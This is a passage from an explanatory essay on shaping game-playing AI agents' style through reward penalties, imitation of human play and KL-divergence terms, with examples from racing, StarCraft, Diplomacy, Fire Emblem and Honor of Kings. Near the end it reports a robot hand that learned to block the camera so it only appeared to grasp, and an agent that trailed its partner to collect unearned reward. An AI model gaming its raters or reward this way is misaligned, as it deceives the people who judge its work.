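When *c* is below 2.5, reckless attempts gain points on average. When it is above 3.33, even fair attempts lose points, so the agent stays behind slower cars. The designers have to choose a value in the narrow range between. Suppose the penalty for contact is 5 points larger in a reckless attempt. With *c* at 1, a fair attempt is then worth 0.7 points and a reckless one −1.4, and any value of *c* from 0 to 3.33 gives the right behaviour. The two kinds of contact are easy to separate in this example, but in a real race the designers have to approximate fault from the cars' positions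 and speeds.

Sophy lost its first team match against leading human drivers in July 2021 by 86 points to 70 and won the second in October by 104 to 52. The win shows that an agent trained to avoid collisions could still beat some of the best drivers in the world. Sony had changed the network, the training and the reward between the matches, so the improvement doesn't show how much the etiquette helped or hurt.

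### How does an agent learn from human games?

Designers can take a style from recordings of people playing instead of describing it in the reward. *Imitation learning* trains a network to predict what the people did. For each recorded situation, the training update makes the person's action more probable.

AlphaStar's designers first trained it to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games of StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Oriol Vinyals and colleagues report that imitation alone produced an agent better than about 84 per cent of ranked players, and that reinforcement learning raised the final version above 99.8 per cent. During reinforcement learning, the designers penalised the agent for departing from the play it had learned from people. They also tied its building order to human games, as described earlier, which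 made it learn many openings.

According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), AlphaStar's penalty was meant to help exploration and keep its strategies varied. It was not meant to make AlphaStar pleasant or familiar to play against. An earlier AlphaStar, which had also started from human games, still built more workers than people do.

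Imitation alone tends to produce weak players, and the clearest figures come from chess. Jacob and colleagues examined Maia, a program trained to predict the moves of people at a particular rating. The version for players rated 1900 to 1999 correctly predicted 53.2 per cent of their moves, but played worse than they did in all but the fastest games. It had learned common reactions without the planning behind them. When the researchers added a search through continuations, guided by Maia's predictions, accuracy rose to 54.3 per cent and the program won more than 85 per cent of its games against the version without search. Up to a point, playing better made the program more human-like, because good human players also plan.

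### The penalty for leaving human play

To control how human an agent is, designers can subtract a penalty from its reward:

average reward − λ × D(π‖τ)

Here π is the agent's policy, τ is a policy trained to imitate people, and λ sets the size of the penalty. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a))

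The sum runs over all available actions *a*. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the agent often does something that people rarely do.

For example, a hero who is nearly dead might be able to retreat, for a reward of 0, or fight on, for an average reward of 1. If people fight on 10 per cent of the time, an agent that always fights has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If λ is 0.5, the agent's total is 1 − (0.5 × 2.3) = −0.15, which is worse than the 0.1 it would get by copying people. The best policy is to fight 45 per cent of the time, for a total of about 0.25.

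In general, the best odds of fighting on are the human odds multiplied by e^(1/λ), which gives the following:

| λ | Chance that the agent fights on | Divergence from human play |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.30 |

Raising λ gradually moves the agent from taking nearly all the available reward to staying near the human habit, so designers can pick any point between the two. But the right value depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward in the example were ten times as large, λ would have to be ten times as large to produce the same behaviour.

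Jacob and colleagues tried several values of λ, the strength of the penalty for departing from human play, in the version of Diplomacy without messages. With λ at 0.1, their agent predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitator. With a milder penalty, λ at 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent more than the same search method without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6 per cent better.

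Diplomacy players, unlike players in a duel, need neighbours who understand their signals. Bakhtin and colleagues tested agents with people in a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six humans. An average player would score one seventh, or about 14 per cent. DORA, an agent trained by self-play from scratch, scored 13 per cent, while two versions of Diplodocus, trained with a penalty for departing from human play, scored 27 and 26 per cent. DORA did very well alongside copies of itself, but one expert noted that it seemed to expect human neighbours to hold back when they were plainly going to attack.

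In two-sided zero-sum games, an agent has no partners to understand, and the 2026 Generals.io agent needed no human data. Designers can still use human data to choose a style or save training time.

### Why did Diplodocus stay unusual?

Diplodocus learned from a large collection of human games but still sent German fleets to Scandinavia. Dharna and colleagues find it surprising that so much human knowledge did not make Diplodocus or Cicero play more cautiously.

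The size of the penalty goes a long way towards explaining it. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its orders with λ at 0.0001, on a scale where winning the whole board scores 1. Suppose the imitation policy gives some set of orders a probability of one in a million. Always choosing those orders then costs

0.0001 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.0014

so they are worthwhile if they raise the expected score by more than about 0.14 percentage points. With λ at 0.1, the same orders would cost 1.38, more than the entire game is worth. Bakhtin and colleagues used a larger λ of 0.01 on the first turn to make the openings more varied and more like human ones, but a fleet strategy develops over several turns.

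Diplodocus also used human data to predict the other players, assuming that they stayed close to human habits to varying degrees. It chose its own orders with the smallest λ, which tied them least to human play. It could therefore learn from human games how France usually behaves and choose a German plan that no human would. If it did this, the human data helped to produce the odd opening. Zijlstra's observation that most French players left the fleets alone is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

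The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different λ values, one with 0.0001 and 0.1 and the other with 0.01 and 0.1. Three experts reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. One called the second version, which had the stronger pull towards human play, "practical" and "boring". He thought the first version was exceptional, though sometimes too aggressive. Another expert called the first version very weak and complained of its "questionable adventures", while the third said it made moves that were unexpected from a human and stronger than a human's. The two versions scored 27 and 26 per cent, each with a standard error of 4 points, so there is no sign that the tamer style lowered the score.

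### Copying one particular player

The imitation policies discussed so far average over thousands of people. In *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025) tried to copy individuals. They built a simplified version of Fire Emblem Heroes, a turn-based game in which two teams of four units fight on a 48-square grid. They then trained enemies to imitate the player they were about to face.

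The training combined three signals. The agent first learned to predict the player's recorded moves. A second network, called a discriminator, then learned to distinguish the agent's moves from the player's, and the agent earned a reward when the discriminator mistook its moves for the player's. Finally, the agent received ordinary rewards for killing enemies and winning. These signals conflicted. In early tests, giving the ordinary rewards more weight made the agent learn to score much faster, but the discriminator's error fell close to zero, a sign that the agent no longer moved like the player.

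Twelve experienced strategy players each played five rounds against a simple scripted enemy, then returned for a second session against a trained one. Six faced agents trained on their own games, and the other six faced an agent trained on somebody else's. The agents copied movement well, and several players recognised their own habit of retreating. But the agents rarely attacked and chose good targets less often than the people they imitated.

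Smid and colleagues' set-up suggests some reasons. To attack, an agent had to choose a compatible square and target, and the program could turn an impossible attack into a move or a wait. Five rounds also provide few examples of good attacks. The reward may have contributed, because any valid action gave 0.3 points and a kill gave 1, so four harmless moves scored more than a kill.

Ten of the twelve players were more satisfied with the mirrored enemy than with the scripted one, although they found it less challenging. The differences and the groups were small. Players who faced someone else's style found the enemy less predictable than players who faced their own, so some of the appeal may have come from facing any learned opponent after a scripted one.

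### Rewarding what a human partner gains

Teammates do not always want an agent to play like a human. Honor of Kings, from the Chinese company Tencent, is a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 30 players chose what they most wanted from a match. The most popular answer, ahead of winning, was a high MVP score, which is the game's rating of a player's own performance. They also wanted to take part in more of the action, have more highlights and collect more resources.

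The obvious method is to add the human's success on these goals to the agent's reward. When Gao and colleagues tried this with a partner program that imitated people, the agent learned to follow its partner for the whole game. It earned reward for being present at successes the partner could have achieved alone. The team's win rate fell so far that the researchers did not test this agent with people.

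Their solution was to count the human's result only when the agent improved it. They first trained a network to predict how well the human would do alongside the original agent, then kept that prediction fixed as a baseline. Suppose the baseline is 5 points in some situation. If the agent takes an action and the human ends up with 5 points or fewer, the human's result has no effect on the update. If the human gets 7, the gain is 2. Another network predicts the typical size of a positive gain, say 1.5, and the action becomes more likely because 2 is higher than that. The agent's usual reward for playing well still counts, and half the training games had no human partner, so that the agent would keep its ability to win.

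The 30 players, half from the top 1 per cent and half from the top 30, then played with the original and the retrained agent without knowing which was which:

| | Top 1%, original | Top 1%, retrained | Top 30%, original | Top 30%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
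| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

The weaker group did better on all four personal goals with the retrained agent than the top players did with the original. But both groups won less often with the retrained agent. If each player split their 20 matches evenly between the two agents, each win rate is based on 150 matches, and drops of this size could be due to chance. The win rate also fell slightly in 10,000 simulated games, though, so the drop is probably real.

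The players preferred the retrained agent anyway. After each match, they rated their teammates from 1 to 5 on reasonable behaviour, helpfulness, quality of the experience and overall preference. The retrained agent was rated higher on the whole, and most players considered its behaviour more reasonable than the original's. One top player said that it "frequently helps me do what I want to do". In one recorded case, the original agent competed with a player for a monster that yields resources, while the retrained agent left it to the player. A human support in Dota would do the same for a core, but the agent had learned this from a reward for the player's success, not from human games.

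Designers can also limit how much helping with personal goals reduces an agent's chances of winning. Gao and colleagues describe a switch that lets the agent help with these goals only while its estimated prospects of winning are above a chosen threshold, and makes it play to win otherwise. Someone who cares mostly about results could set the threshold high.

People can rate only what they notice, so an agent trained on players' ratings could learn to look helpful without being helpful. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand through one camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to be grasping it. Gao and colleagues made this kind of deception less likely by rewarding measured results in the game and using ratings only as a final check.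 An agent could still raise a player's MVP score in ways that don't help the team, which may partly explain the lower win rate.

### What is lost when odd play disappears?

A style that people find natural can cost strength, but it can also prevent discoveries. AlphaGo's model of human play gave its famous move 37 against Lee Sedol a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Suppose that the move raised the chance of winning by 2 percentage points over the one a professional would have played. With a KL penalty, an agent choosing between the two would pick move 37 at least half the time only if

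λ ≤ 0.02 / ln(9,999) ≈ 0.002

With a larger λ, the agent would usually have played the familiar move, and spectators would have seen nothing strange and professionals would have had nothing to learn from it. The penalty is the same for a brilliant move as for an equally rare foolish one, so only the reward the agent expects separates them. Staying near human play protects the agent from a blunder when its estimate of that reward is wrong, but also keeps it from playing a good new move when the estimate is right.

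In Dota, similar pressure might have removed the agent's habits of dropping four wards in one spot, buying back early and sharing gold evenly. Nobody seems to have trained a strong Dota agent at several values of λ to see which habits disappear first. A habit that wins more games should take a larger λ to remove, so the experiment would also help separate useful habits from accidental ones.

Designers can give an agent different styles for different purposes. Jacob and colleagues applied their penalty while the agent chose its moves, so they could change λ without retraining the networks. A studio could use the same method to offer players a familiar opponent and professionals a stranger one to study.
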